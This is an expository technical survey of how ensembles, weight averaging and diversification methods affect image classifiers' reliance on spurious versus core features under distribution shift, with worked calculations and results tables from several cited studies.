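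Teney and colleagues extended the MNIST-CIFAR images to four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four blocks predict the label. In each test set, only one block does, and the others are random. For each test set, the table compares the best of 32 networks trained with different seeds to networks trained on images where only that block predicted the label. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

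| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 seeds, all blocks predictive | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Only this block predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The network learned the digit with every seed, although the same architecture could learn the other blocks. Five repetitions gave the same result. This experiment varied only the seed, and for the effects of architecture and training settings, Teney and colleagues rely on earlier work by Shah and colleagues.

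Both results could hold if the random seed affects which features a network learns when several are about equally easy to learn, but not when one is much easier than the rest.

### The multi-view model

A network can recognise a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, and most photographs of cars show all of these. Allen-Zhu and Li call such data "multi-view". In their simplest example, features $v_1$ and $v_2$ indicate class 1, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ indicate class 2. In class 1, 80% of images contain both $v_1$ and $v_2$ at full strength, 10% contain $v_1$ but not $v_2$, and 10% contain $v_2$ but not $v_1$. Each image also contains a trace of $v_3$ or $v_4$ at a tenth of full strength, as when a headlight looks slightly like a cat's eye. Class 2 has the same structure with the two pairs of features swapped.

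A network trained by gradient descent then goes through two stages:

1. It quickly learns one feature for each class, say $v_1$ and $v_3$. These are enough to classify 90% of the training images: all those with both features, and half of those with one. Once the network classifies these images with a large margin, they produce almost no gradient.
2. Too few images remain to teach it $v_2$ and $v_4$, so it memorises them by their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and about 90% on new ones.

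The starting weights determine which feature of each pair a network learns. Suppose that, among many networks, half learned the class 1 feature $v_1$ and half learned the other class 1 feature, $v_2$. A new image contains only $v_2$ and the class 2 feature $v_3$ at a tenth of full strength. The networks that learned $v_2$ give class 1 a score of about 1, and the others give it about 0, so the average is about 0.5. The average for class 2 is only about 0.05, because only half the networks learned $v_3$ and it is faint in this image. The ensemble therefore classifies the image correctly, even though half its networks fail to.

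The theorem covers a two-layer convolutional network and many classes. Each class has two features, and all the features are at right angles to one another. Let $\mu$ be the share of images that show only one of their two features clearly. A single network fits the training set perfectly but has a test error between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$. An ensemble of a modest number of networks has a test error of at most $0.001\mu$. If $\mu$ were 1%, the single network's error would be about 0.5% and the ensemble's would be at most 0.001%.

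Experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, fit this account. Ten separately trained copies of one ResNet averaged 76.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and their ensemble reached 81.1%. Training all ten together as one large network gave 73.2%, so the gain did not come from size. Ensembles brought no gain on artificial data that was drawn from normal distributions and lacked multiple views.

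In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li split the channels of a middle layer's output into eight parts and gave each of eight networks a different part. The networks' average accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but their ensemble's accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Each part therefore held enough information to classify most images, and the parts complemented one another.

### One network can hold all the features

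A single network in this model can learn all four features, but it stops early because fitting the labels doesn't require all four. Knowledge distillation instead trains a new network to reproduce an ensemble's scores. On an image of class 1 with both features and a trace of $v_4$, the ensemble's scores for classes 1 and 2 are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A network that has learned only $v_3$ gives class 2 a score of 0 on this image, so it has to learn $v_4$ to match the ensemble. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that distillation brings a single network's error down to the ensemble's bound of $0.001\mu$.

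On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the ResNet's accuracy to about 79%. An ensemble of ten distilled networks reached 80.4%, slightly below the original ensemble's 81.1%. This is what one would expect if each distilled network already had most of the features.

All the features in this theory are core features, and the test data come from the training distribution. If one of the two views were a background, networks trained from some seeds would learn the background and others would learn the object. Those that learned the background would make errors if backgrounds changed at test time, but the theorem does not cover that shift.

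### How equal do the features have to be?

Allen-Zhu and Li allow one view to be consistently stronger than the other, and prove that the starting weights can still reverse the order in which a network learns them. The network's activation function suggests how likely this is. In their main case it grows as the fourth power of small inputs. Let $s$ be the strength of a view and $g$ the best alignment of any hidden unit with it. The growth equation from Shen and colleagues' model of data augmentation then becomes

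$$\frac{dg}{dt} = s^4 g^3,$$

so a view that starts at alignment $g_0$ takes a time of about $1/(2s^4g_0^2)$ to become large. The weaker view wins this race only if its starting alignment is ahead by more than the square of the ratio of strengths. If the alignments are random draws from a bell curve and each class has ten hidden units, the rule gives roughly these chances:

| Advantage of the stronger view | Chance that the weaker view wins |
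|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 100% | 2% |

More hidden units lower the weaker view's chances further, because the best of many random draws varies less. In this simplified race, the seed affects which view wins when the gap in strength is small, but has little effect once one view is twice as strong as the other.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three architectures (a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) from ten seeds each. The training images showed simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. The test images combined these cues freely, so the predictions showed which cue a network followed. All three architectures relied mainly on colour, and the ResNet also made some use of the other cues.

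They then looked at how many starting points lead to each cue. They trained ResNets to use one particular cue, changed the weights by random amounts and trained again. Even after large changes, networks that had used colour returned to it. Networks that had used shape, size or orientation shifted towards colour as the changes grew. If most starting points lead to colour, that would explain why the ten seeds agree.

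The paper's results on photographs of faces fit less well with the idea that seeds change which cues a network relies on whenever no cue dominates. Ethnicity, gender and age each predicted the label, and none dominated. Yet all the architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and Scimeca and colleagues report that this ranking held across runs. The networks may have blended the cues in similar proportions each time. They probably also used an unlabelled cue, since none of the three could account for their perfect accuracy on images like those in training.

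Networks trained from different seeds can therefore learn the same features even when no cue is dominant. For their features to differ, the cues may have to be very close in availability, as two views of a car might be, and each network may have to rely on one cue instead of blending them. A direct test would vary the gap in availability and count how many seeds lead to reliance on each cue, but none of these experiments does this. MultiColorMNIST and SingleColorMNIST, which differ in how many colour cues they contain, come closer to such a test.

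### Disagreement is weak evidence of different features

Networks trained from different random seeds make different predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that these networks disagreed with each other on many more images than snapshots from a single training run did. The weights of separately trained networks pointed in almost perpendicular directions. The starting weights contributed more to the disagreement than the order of the training examples did.

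The amount of disagreement has a ceiling. If two networks are each 90% accurate on ten classes and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on

$$2(0.9)(0.1) + (0.1)^2 \cdot \tfrac{8}{9} \approx 18.9\%$$

of the images. The last term covers images on which both are wrong but choose different classes. In the experiments, networks from different seeds stayed below the corresponding ceiling, so they shared some of their mistakes. Fort and colleagues measured only how often predictions differ. Two networks that both rely on the background can disagree about an ambiguous landscape.

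Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, ask whether disagreement can reveal a shortcut. They use a standard measure of an ensemble's uncertainty about which model is right. For $M$ networks with predicted probabilities $p_m$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$, it is

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. If three networks are each certain of a different one of three classes, $I$ takes its maximum. If all three networks consider the classes equally likely, $I$ is zero.

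The researchers sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and trained ensembles of three networks. In some datasets, the colour of the whole image or of a single pixel indicated the class in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They tested the ensembles on zeros, which were not in the training data, and examined the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence. After training with a strong colour shortcut, each network's predictions had nearly full confidence, but the networks disagreed with one another, and $I$ was close to its maximum. Without a shortcut, disagreement varied widely between images. The single-pixel shortcut had a weaker effect, and when it predicted the class perfectly, the networks began to agree again later in training.

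Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the networks conflict because at most one of them can have learned the true rule. But all three may have relied on colour and extended that rule differently to images without the familiar colours. The zeros are consistent with both explanations. Testing the networks on images that pair one class's colour with another class's digit could distinguish between them, because networks that all follow colour would agree on the wrong class.

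Disagreement between networks can also fail as a warning sign of shortcuts. Ambiguous data can produce conflicting predictions even when no network uses a shortcut, and networks can agree because they all use the same shortcut.

### Changing more than the seed

If changing the seed makes too little difference to what networks learn, developers can change the training method. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 image classifiers, comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with increasingly different models. Some differed only in the seed, others in training settings, architecture, training objective or dataset. To keep the comparison fair, the main analysis used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet.

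The researchers counted the images that exactly one model of a pair classified correctly. This share grew with each larger difference in how the two models were trained, from a different random seed to a different dataset. The accuracy gained by averaging the two models' predictions grew too. A ResNet-50 had 76.5% accuracy, and ALIGN, which learned from captioned web images, had 75.5%. Averaging their predictions gave 83.4%. Two wrong predictions rarely average to a right one, so ALIGN must have been right and the ResNet wrong on at least about 7% of all images.

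The models also made different kinds of errors, with a version of CLIP doing better than the ResNet on human-made objects and worse on nature. Each model tended to be more confident on the images that only it classified correctly, so averaging their predictions can favour the correct one. Networks with different seeds hardly showed this pattern. Even a much weaker model could help, as adding a CLIP model with 63.3% accuracy to a ResNet-50 with 76.2% gave a combined accuracy of 77.7%.

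These results support part of the claim by Teney and colleagues, since changing seeds and settings changed the errors least. Changing the architecture changed them more, although experiments by Scimeca and colleagues show that different architectures can still rely on the same dominant cue. Errors differed most between models trained on different data, often with different objectives as well, so part of the gain from combining these models comes from more varied data. All these accuracies were measured on ordinary ImageNet images, so they do not show that the combined models rely less on shortcuts.

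### Joining features from several networks

Averaging gives each network's prediction a fixed weight. Alternatively, a developer can combine the networks' final features into one list and fit a new linear layer to all of them. Like last-layer retraining, this lets the developer choose the weight of each feature, but the features come from several networks instead of one.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues joined the features of the ResNet-50 with those of a second network, then added features to a linear classifier in order of a diversity score. The table shows how many features the classifier needed on average to reach 76% accuracy on ImageNet.

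| What differs in the second network | Features needed |
|---|---|
| Seed | 2,304 |
| Training settings | 2,057 |
| Architecture | 1,392 |
| Dataset | 512 |

A ResNet-50 already has 2,048 final features, so training a second one from a different seed added little that was useful for ImageNet. The low number in the last row may be partly due to the quality of the second network's own features. In a separate test, mixtures of features from two networks beat either network's full set, even with no more features in total than the ResNet alone. The mixture of ResNet and CLIP features did best.

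Zhang and Bottou argue in *Learning Useful Representations for Shifting Tasks and Distributions* (2022) that features that add little on the training distribution can still be useful after a shift. They trained the same network several times with different seeds, froze the copies, joined their features and fit one linear layer on top. On new tasks and distributions, the joined features did substantially better than a network of similar total size trained in a single run. Their explanation, which resembles the multi-view theory, is that nothing in a single run pushes the network to learn features that do not further reduce its training loss.

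The method can only collect features that the separate runs have learned. If every run learns the digit, as in the four-block images, the joined list mostly repeats the digit.

*Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (2026) therefore adds a diversity penalty. Its method, DOREEN, trains networks with a penalty for similar features, both within a network and between networks, then joins their features. It puts the similarity of every pair of features in a matrix, with identical features scoring 1, and rewards a large determinant. For two features with similarity $r$, the determinant is $1 - r^2$, which is 1 for unrelated features and 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9.

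A short argument shows how strong the penalty between networks has to be. Let $\lambda$ be the lowest loss that the first network's features allow, and assume that no further feature would reduce it. Let $\delta$ be the highest loss at which a single feature still counts as informative, and $\alpha$ the penalty for repeating a feature. For the second network, repeating a known feature costs at least $\lambda + \alpha$, while a new informative feature costs at most $\delta$. The new feature is cheaper whenever

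$$\alpha > \delta - \lambda.$$

Using an uninformative feature increases the loss by more than $\delta$, so minimizing the loss does not favor noise. The proof treats two features as either identical or completely different, and it assumes that training finds the solution with the lowest loss. Simplicity bias makes the assumption about training doubtful if the new feature is much harder to learn.

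The penalty also works when the network already fits every training example, as happens when a shortcut predicts the label perfectly. FeAT then has no errors to learn from, and *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* proves that FeAT learns nothing beyond what ERM learns.

Neither joining features nor penalising repetition identifies the core feature. The new features may themselves be spurious and, as with FeAT, a final layer trained by ERM can still favour the shortcut. DOREEN therefore relies on a later training stage with an objective such as the invariance penalty. Even then, a larger set of features may be a drawback, because those unrelated to the label can weaken the contribution of the core ones.

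## Why can averaging models help when each relies on spurious features?

Suppose two classifiers label a photograph of a brown dog on grass as a dog, a cow or a camel. In their training photographs, dogs were black and stood on floors, cows were spotted and stood on grass, and camels were brown and stood on sand. Both classifiers use the animal's shape, which is a core feature. One also uses the background, and because grass suggests a cow, its scores for dog, cow and camel are (0.4, 0.6, 0). The other also uses the fur, and because brown suggests a camel, its scores are (0.4, 0, 0.6). Each classifier alone picks the wrong class, but their average scores are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so averaging them gives the correct label, dog.

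Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that relying on many different spurious features can be safer than relying on a few, whereas most earlier work tried to remove spurious features altogether. Averaging helps in the example because the two misleading cues point to different wrong classes, while both classifiers give "dog" some score because of the animal's shape. This requires at least three classes, because with only two, two wrong classifiers always favour the same class and their average is wrong too.

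### Counting the failures

To calculate how often averaging helps, Lin and colleagues use three equally common classes and images with several core and several spurious features. Each feature has three possible values, one for each class. For example, the background can be floor, grass or sand. Core features always have the value for the true class, and in training the spurious features do too. At test time, each spurious feature keeps that value with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, it takes one of the three values at random, so it has the value for each wrong class with probability $p/3$.

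Each model uses some of these features. With unlimited training data and little noise, ERM gives them equal weights, so each feature in effect adds one point to the class it indicates, and the model predicts the class with the most points.

Take a model with two core and three spurious features. The true class always gets at least two points, so the model can fail in only two ways:

- All three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which wins by three points to two. This has probability $2(p/3)^3 = 2p^3/27$.
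- Two of them point to one wrong class and the third points to the other. The true class then ties with a wrong one at two points each, and the model loses half of these ties. The tie has probability $6(p/3)^3 = 6p^3/27$, so it adds $3p^3/27$ to the error.

The total error is $5p^3/27$, according to the proof in the paper's appendix. The main text gives $p^3/9$, which is the contribution of the ties alone.

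Now average this model's predictions with those of a second model that uses two other core features and three other spurious ones. The true class starts with four points, and the pair can fail only in these cases:

| Where the six spurious features point | True class against strongest rival | Probability | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six to one wrong class | 4–6 | $2(p/3)^6$ | All |
| Five to one wrong class, one to the other | 4–5 | $12(p/3)^6$ | All |
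| Five to one wrong class, one to the true class | 5–5 | $12(p/3)^5(1-2p/3)$ | Half |
| Four to one wrong class, two to the other | 4–4 | $30(p/3)^6$ | Half |

These add up to an error of

$$\frac{2p^5}{81} + \frac{17p^6}{729}.$$

At $p = 0.9$, a single model is about 86.5% accurate and the pair about 97.3%. In a simulation with 20,000 training examples, the figures were 86.6% and 97.4%.

A model that used only core features would never fail in this setting, so the spurious features do no good in themselves. Averaging limits the damage when the models already use them. For a model with $n_v$ core and $n_s$ spurious features, Lin and colleagues show that accuracy under the shift rises with

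$$t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}.$$

Averaging two such models with no spurious features in common multiplies $t$ by $\sqrt{2}$, because the expected lead of the true class doubles while the random variation in the votes grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If the models share all their spurious features, the variation also doubles and $t$ doesn't change. Sharing core features makes no difference when their predictions are averaged.

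Averaging with a weak model can make performance worse. At $p = 0.9$, a model with five core and 20 spurious features has $t = 1.57$. Averaging it with a model that has 20 other spurious features and no core ones lowers $t$ to 1.42. If the second model also has one core feature, $t$ is 1.58, about the same as for the first model alone.

### When the cues fail together

The calculation assumes that spurious features fail independently, but photographs from a new country may differ in background, lighting and breed of animal all at once. If all six spurious features in the example always switched to the same class together, the single model and the pair would both fail whenever that class was wrong. This would happen with probability $2p/3$, or 60% of the time at $p = 0.9$.

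Even with independent features, the accuracies are averages over many possible shifts. In the paper's model, a random draw decides how each spurious feature looks for a whole class in one test distribution. An unlucky draw makes a model misclassify almost every image of that class. Averaging makes such failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. The pair is therefore no better than one model by the worst-case standard that Nagarajan and colleagues use to define core features. Lin and colleagues consider that standard too pessimistic to explain why averaging works on real data, where methods that try to isolate core features have often failed to beat ERM.

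### Thirty-two colour cues or one

Lin and colleagues tested their argument on MultiColorMNIST, a set of images that each show a handwritten digit and 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch indicates the digit perfectly, and each patch has its own code matching colours to digits. At test time, each patch has probability $p$ of taking a random colour from a set of ten. SingleColorMNIST is the same except that all 32 patches in an image have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature.

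The researchers trained small networks from different random seeds and averaged their predictions. The table shows accuracy on the shifted test data.

| $p$ | MultiColor, one network | MultiColor, two | MultiColor, sixteen | SingleColor, one network | SingleColor, sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 78.6% | 86.8% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| 0.80 | 48.6% | 55.3% | 64.9% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 29.3% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

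Blacking out one patch at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed showed which patches each network used. Each network relied on a different subset, and the averaged predictions depended on more patches than a single network's did. When there was one shared colour cue, every network learned the same shortcut and averaging brought almost no gain. This fits the evidence that random seeds affect which features a network learns mainly when several are about equally easy to learn.

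The experiment is weaker evidence that averaging lets the core feature outweigh the spurious ones. On SingleColorMNIST, a classifier that used only the colour would have an accuracy of $1 - 0.9p$, or 37%, 28% and 19% for the three rows. The networks' results are almost the same, so the networks seem to have ignored the digit. On MultiColorMNIST, some or all of the gain could also come from pooling colours. Even at $p = 0.9$, a patch's colour matches the right digit 19% of the time and each wrong digit only 9% of the time, so using more patches helps even if the digit is ignored. If the colours matched one particular wrong digit more often than the right one, pooling them would reinforce the error.

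### Gains peak at intermediate difficulty

A bachelor's thesis by Hidayat (2026), *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, varies how hard the shortcut is to learn. Each image shows the black silhouette of a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, each digit has its own set of $N$ backgrounds, so a network could classify every image by memorising which backgrounds go with which digit. A larger $N$ makes this harder because there are more backgrounds to memorise. The test images use the same backgrounds but assign each set to a different digit.

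The experiment compared one small convolutional network with an average of eight, all trained with squared-error loss. With four backgrounds per digit, averaging raised test accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With eight backgrounds per digit, it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With 32 or more, a single network was already above 91% accurate, so averaging could add little. With very few backgrounds, the networks almost always predicted the digit that the background indicated, and averaging did not help.

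The likely reason is that all the networks learn a very easy shortcut and none needs a very hard one. When the shortcut is of intermediate difficulty, each network may memorise some backgrounds but not others, so their mistakes differ. At $N = 8$, averaging reduced the share of predictions that followed the background from 26.9% to 16.3%. Averaging must have cancelled some of the mistakes that the background caused, because the networks trained independently and it can't have changed what any of them had learned.

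The gain at $N = 8$ has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 8.4 to 26.8 points, and it depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, accuracy at $N = 8$ was about 38% for one network and 37% for eight. The largest gain with that loss was 5.3 points, at $N = 16$. The architecture also matters, as a single larger network reached only 13.0% at $N = 8$ even with squared-error loss, apparently because it could memorise more backgrounds. The experiments used synthetic images with a perfect shortcut, and Hidayat did not test the result on standard datasets such as Waterbirds.

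### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Averaging the predictions of several networks requires running all of them on every image. Weight averaging produces a single network, which costs no more to run than one of the originals. For two networks with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the two methods compute

$$f_{\text{output}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}f(x;\theta_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}f(x;\theta_2), \qquad f_{\text{weight}}(x) = f\!\left(x;\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2)\right).$$

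Averaging the weights of networks that differ only in their final linear layer gives the same result as averaging their outputs. When the networks differ throughout and started from separate random weights, the weight-averaged network usually does no better than guessing, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

Weight averaging works better after fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a new dataset). When two networks are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, accuracy often stays high along the whole straight line between their parameters. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, and they don't yet know why it occurs.

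Weight averaging often does slightly better than output averaging on shifted data. Lin and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which one layer selects features and the next weights them. Under output averaging, a feature that both networks use counts twice as much as one that only one network uses. Weight averaging applies this doubling in each of the two layers, so the shared feature counts four times as much.

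Averaging helps if the features the models share are mostly core features. In one simulation, two models each used five core and 20 spurious features, but they shared four core features and only one spurious feature. Weight averaging reached 99.9% accuracy and output averaging reached 98.9%. If the models shared many spurious features, weight averaging would amplify those instead.

Lin and colleagues conjecture that real networks mostly share core features, because there are few core features to learn and very many spurious ones. As a first test, they combined CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaging the two models' weights worked better than averaging their outputs on variants of ImageNet, but no better on recognising scenes, car models, textures and food, for which the network should have learned few relevant core features during fine-tuning.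 These results fit the conjecture, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Combining CLIP with its fine-tuned copy

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate there but less accurate on shifted data. WiSE-FT, a method introduced by Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, recovers the lost accuracy by averaging the original parameters $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned ones $\theta_1$:

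$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The next table uses $\alpha = 0.5$. "Shifted" is the average over five test sets: ImageNet-V2, sketches, artistic renditions, objects in unusual positions and settings, and photographs that an earlier network misclassified. The last row shows results for a modified method by Lin and colleagues.

| Model | Larger CLIP, ImageNet | Larger CLIP, shifted | Smaller CLIP, ImageNet | Smaller CLIP, shifted |
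|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 86.8% | 76.9% | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| BANG | – | – | 81.6% | 64.9% |

For both sizes of CLIP, the averaged model is more accurate on shifted data than either of the two models it combines, and it keeps all the accuracy gained on ImageNet. Choosing the best $\alpha$ for the shifted data would have raised the larger model's accuracy there only from 76.9% to 77.4%. Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less important. Wortsman and colleagues found that two learning rates with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet could differ by as much as 8 points on shifted data, which ordinary validation would miss.

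To find out where the gain comes from, Lin and colleagues sorted the test images by which of the three models classified them correctly. On the shifted test sets, WiSE-FT correctly classified many images that both parents got wrong, as in the example of the dog. Images that both parents got right and WiSE-FT got wrong made up only about 0.5% of each dataset. Maps of the image regions behind each prediction also suggest that the parents use different features and that the averaged model uses more of them.

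These results don't show that the features are spurious. Only one of the parent models was trained on ImageNet, so part of WiSE-FT's advantage may come from more varied data.

### An overconfident partner

On some of the shifted test sets, such as the artistic renditions, WiSE-FT lost accuracy on images that exactly one of the two models it averages classified correctly. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the fine-tuned model. On the photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them, the fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time, but it gave its chosen class an average probability of over 70%. An overconfident model that is wrong can outweigh a correct but less confident one.

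In the voting example, multiplying the second model's scores by more than five leaves its own predictions unchanged. But each of its features then outweighs all five of the other model's features together, so the other model can only break ties. At $p = 0.9$, the pair's accuracy falls from 97.3% to about 93.5%.

Wortsman and colleagues had found a more favourable pattern, in which the original CLIP was more confident on shifted data and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. Each model therefore tended to determine the combined prediction where it was more accurate. But Wortsman's group had fine-tuned only the final layer, whereas Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network.

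Their remedy, Balanced Averaging (BANG), fine-tunes the model to be less confident, then averages the weights as before. It combines mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes. On the smaller CLIP model, BANG raised average accuracy on shifted data from 63.0% to 64.9%.

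Mixup and label smoothing also improve the fine-tuned model itself, from 53.8% to 56.6% on shifted data, so better-matched confidence may not be the whole explanation. To separate the two effects, the researchers reduced the ordinary fine-tuned model's weight in every layer of the average. The average then scored 64.1%, achieving more than half of BANG's gain. This figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best weight separately for each shifted test set. Reducing the weight of the final layer alone did not help, which suggests that the imbalance affects the whole network.

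BANG also corrected more of the fine-tuned model's mistakes. The share of images that the fine-tuned model got wrong but both the original CLIP and the averaged model got right rose from 10.6% to 13.4%. Flipping, rotating or recolouring the training images did not reduce overconfidence and raised the averaged model's accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain the benefit of averaging by splitting the error into parts. Suppose $M$ training runs use the same kind of data but differ in random choices such as the order of examples. For squared-error loss, the expected error of the weight-averaged model on the test distribution is

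$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\right] + O(\bar{\Delta}^2).$$

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible runs. The variance measures how much a single run's prediction differs from that average, and the covariance measures how far two runs deviate in the same direction. The last term, $\bar{\Delta}^2$, depends on the distance between the models' weights and their mean. It appears because weight averaging only approximates output averaging.

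Averaging more models reduces the contribution of the variance to the error, but never reduces the bias. The covariance between models limits the gain. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5, averaging 20 models lowers the sum of these two terms from 1 to 0.525, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. If all runs make the same predictions, the covariance equals the variance and averaging gains nothing.

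Ramé and colleagues link variance to diversity shift and bias to correlation shift. Under diversity shift, the test inputs differ from anything in training, so the training data hardly constrain the predictions and separate runs diverge, which makes the variance large. They prove a version of this for very wide networks, where the variance grows with the distance between training and test inputs. Under correlation shift, a correlation changes on familiar inputs. All the runs have learned the old relation and make the same mistake, which is bias. Averaging should therefore help with diversity shift but not with correlation shift.

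Their method, DiWA, tries to lower the covariance without moving the weights too far apart:

1. Start every run from the same pretrained network and the same final layer.
2. Fine-tune it many times with different learning rates, dropout, weight decay, example orders and random augmentations, all within a moderate range.
3. Average the weights of all the runs, or add runs in order of validation accuracy and keep only those that don't lower the accuracy of the average.

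With more extreme settings or different starting points for the final layer, the average could do worse than the individual models.

DiWA was tested on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections in which diversity shift dominates. Each model is trained on some styles or locations and tested on one that was left out. A single ERM run had an average accuracy of 65.6%, and averaging weights saved during one run raised this to 67.1%. Averaging the weights of 20 separate runs gave 67.6%, and 60 runs gave 68.0%. Averaging within a single run was therefore enough to get most of the improvement. Averaging the predictions of 20 runs gave 67.2%, slightly less than averaging their weights.

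Varying how the models were trained also helped. On one test set of artistic images, a single ERM model reached 62.9% accuracy, and an average of 20 ERM models reached 67.3%. Averaging models trained with three different objectives raised this to 68.4%.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) applies the same decomposition to language models. It reports that when specialised models train for longer before merging, their bias falls but their variance rises, and simple weight averaging performs worse. Merging methods that discard small or conflicting parameter values reduce the variance and benefit from the longer training.

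As Ramé and colleagues predicted, averaging failed on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test environment. One ERM network scored 10.3% there, an average of 20 networks' predictions scored 9.9%, and an average of their weights scored 10.6%. When the researchers used the test environment to choose settings, ERM reached 21.5% and training with the penalty from *Invariant Risk Minimization* reached 58.5%, but the weight average stayed at 10.6%.

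This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who find that averaging helps when spurious correlations no longer hold, but the training data differ. In the animal example, every cue matches the class in training, so a brown dog on grass is a new combination. The training data don't determine how to weigh its cues, so models that rely on different cues can disagree. Colored MNIST has a single colour cue, and its training data include both digit classes in both colours. These data determine how to weigh colour against shape, so the networks all make the same mistake when the colours are reversed.

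## Can models be trained to rely on different features?

Averaging can't remove a shortcut that every network has learned. Diversification methods try to stop the networks from all learning the same shortcut by penalizing them for fitting the training labels in the same way. The penalty can compare either the networks' gradients on the training images or their predictions on extra, unlabelled images. Ideally, one of the networks will then use the core feature, though someone still has to find out which one.

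### Penalising aligned gradients

The gradient of a model's score with respect to its input indicates which features the model uses at that point, because it shows which changes to the input would change the score. Teney and colleagues train many small classifiers $g_1, g_2, \dots$ in parallel, usually on features $h$ from a shared network, and penalise each pair for having similar gradients:

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i^*(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j^*(h).$$

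Here $g_i^*$ is the score of the class that classifier $i$ ranks highest. If $R(g_i)$ is the classification loss and $h_k$ is training example $k$, the whole objective is

$$\sum_i R(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \sum_k \delta_{ij}(h_k).$$

Suppose $h$ has one number for a digit and one for a vehicle, and both are 1 in a training example. Two classifiers with scores $2h_{\text{digit}}$ and $2h_{\text{vehicle}}$ both output 2. Their gradients are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so the penalty is 0, compared with 4 for two classifiers that both use the digit. If the digit's number changes to −1 in a test image and the vehicle's stays at 1, the scores become −2 and 2. The labels fix the scores on the training examples, while the penalty makes the classifiers' scores differ on other inputs. Pushing the classifiers' weights apart would not guarantee this, because two networks with different weights can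 compute the same function if their hidden units are in a different order.

All the unpenalised networks learned the digit in the four-block images, but a collection of 32 penalised classifiers included useful ones for every block. The best accuracies were 95.6% for the digit, 81.8% for the house number, 69.2% for clothing and 61.1% for the vehicle. Most classifiers still used the easier blocks, so larger collections did better on the hard ones. The best accuracy on clothing rose from 59.6% with eight classifiers to 71.7% with 96. Spectral decoupling had helped a network learn shape on Colored MNIST, but training with it picked up only the digit on these images, where the digit agrees with the label in every training example.

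The gains on ordinary photographs were small. In one dataset, the training images show activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test images show them elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 classifiers reached 67.1% accuracy with the penalty and 64.9% without it. Spectral decoupling reached 67.0%.

### Disagreement on unlabelled images

Gradients may not separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a digit. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, compare predictions instead. Their method, D-BAT, needs a set of unlabelled images from outside the training distribution:

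1. Train a model $h_1$ by ERM.
2. Train a new model $h_2$ on the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with $h_1$ on the unlabelled images.

With two classes, the penalty on an unlabelled image is

$$A = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to class 0. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the models would pick different classes if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. If both give 90% to the same class, the penalty is 1.71. If they give 90% to opposite classes, it is 0.20.

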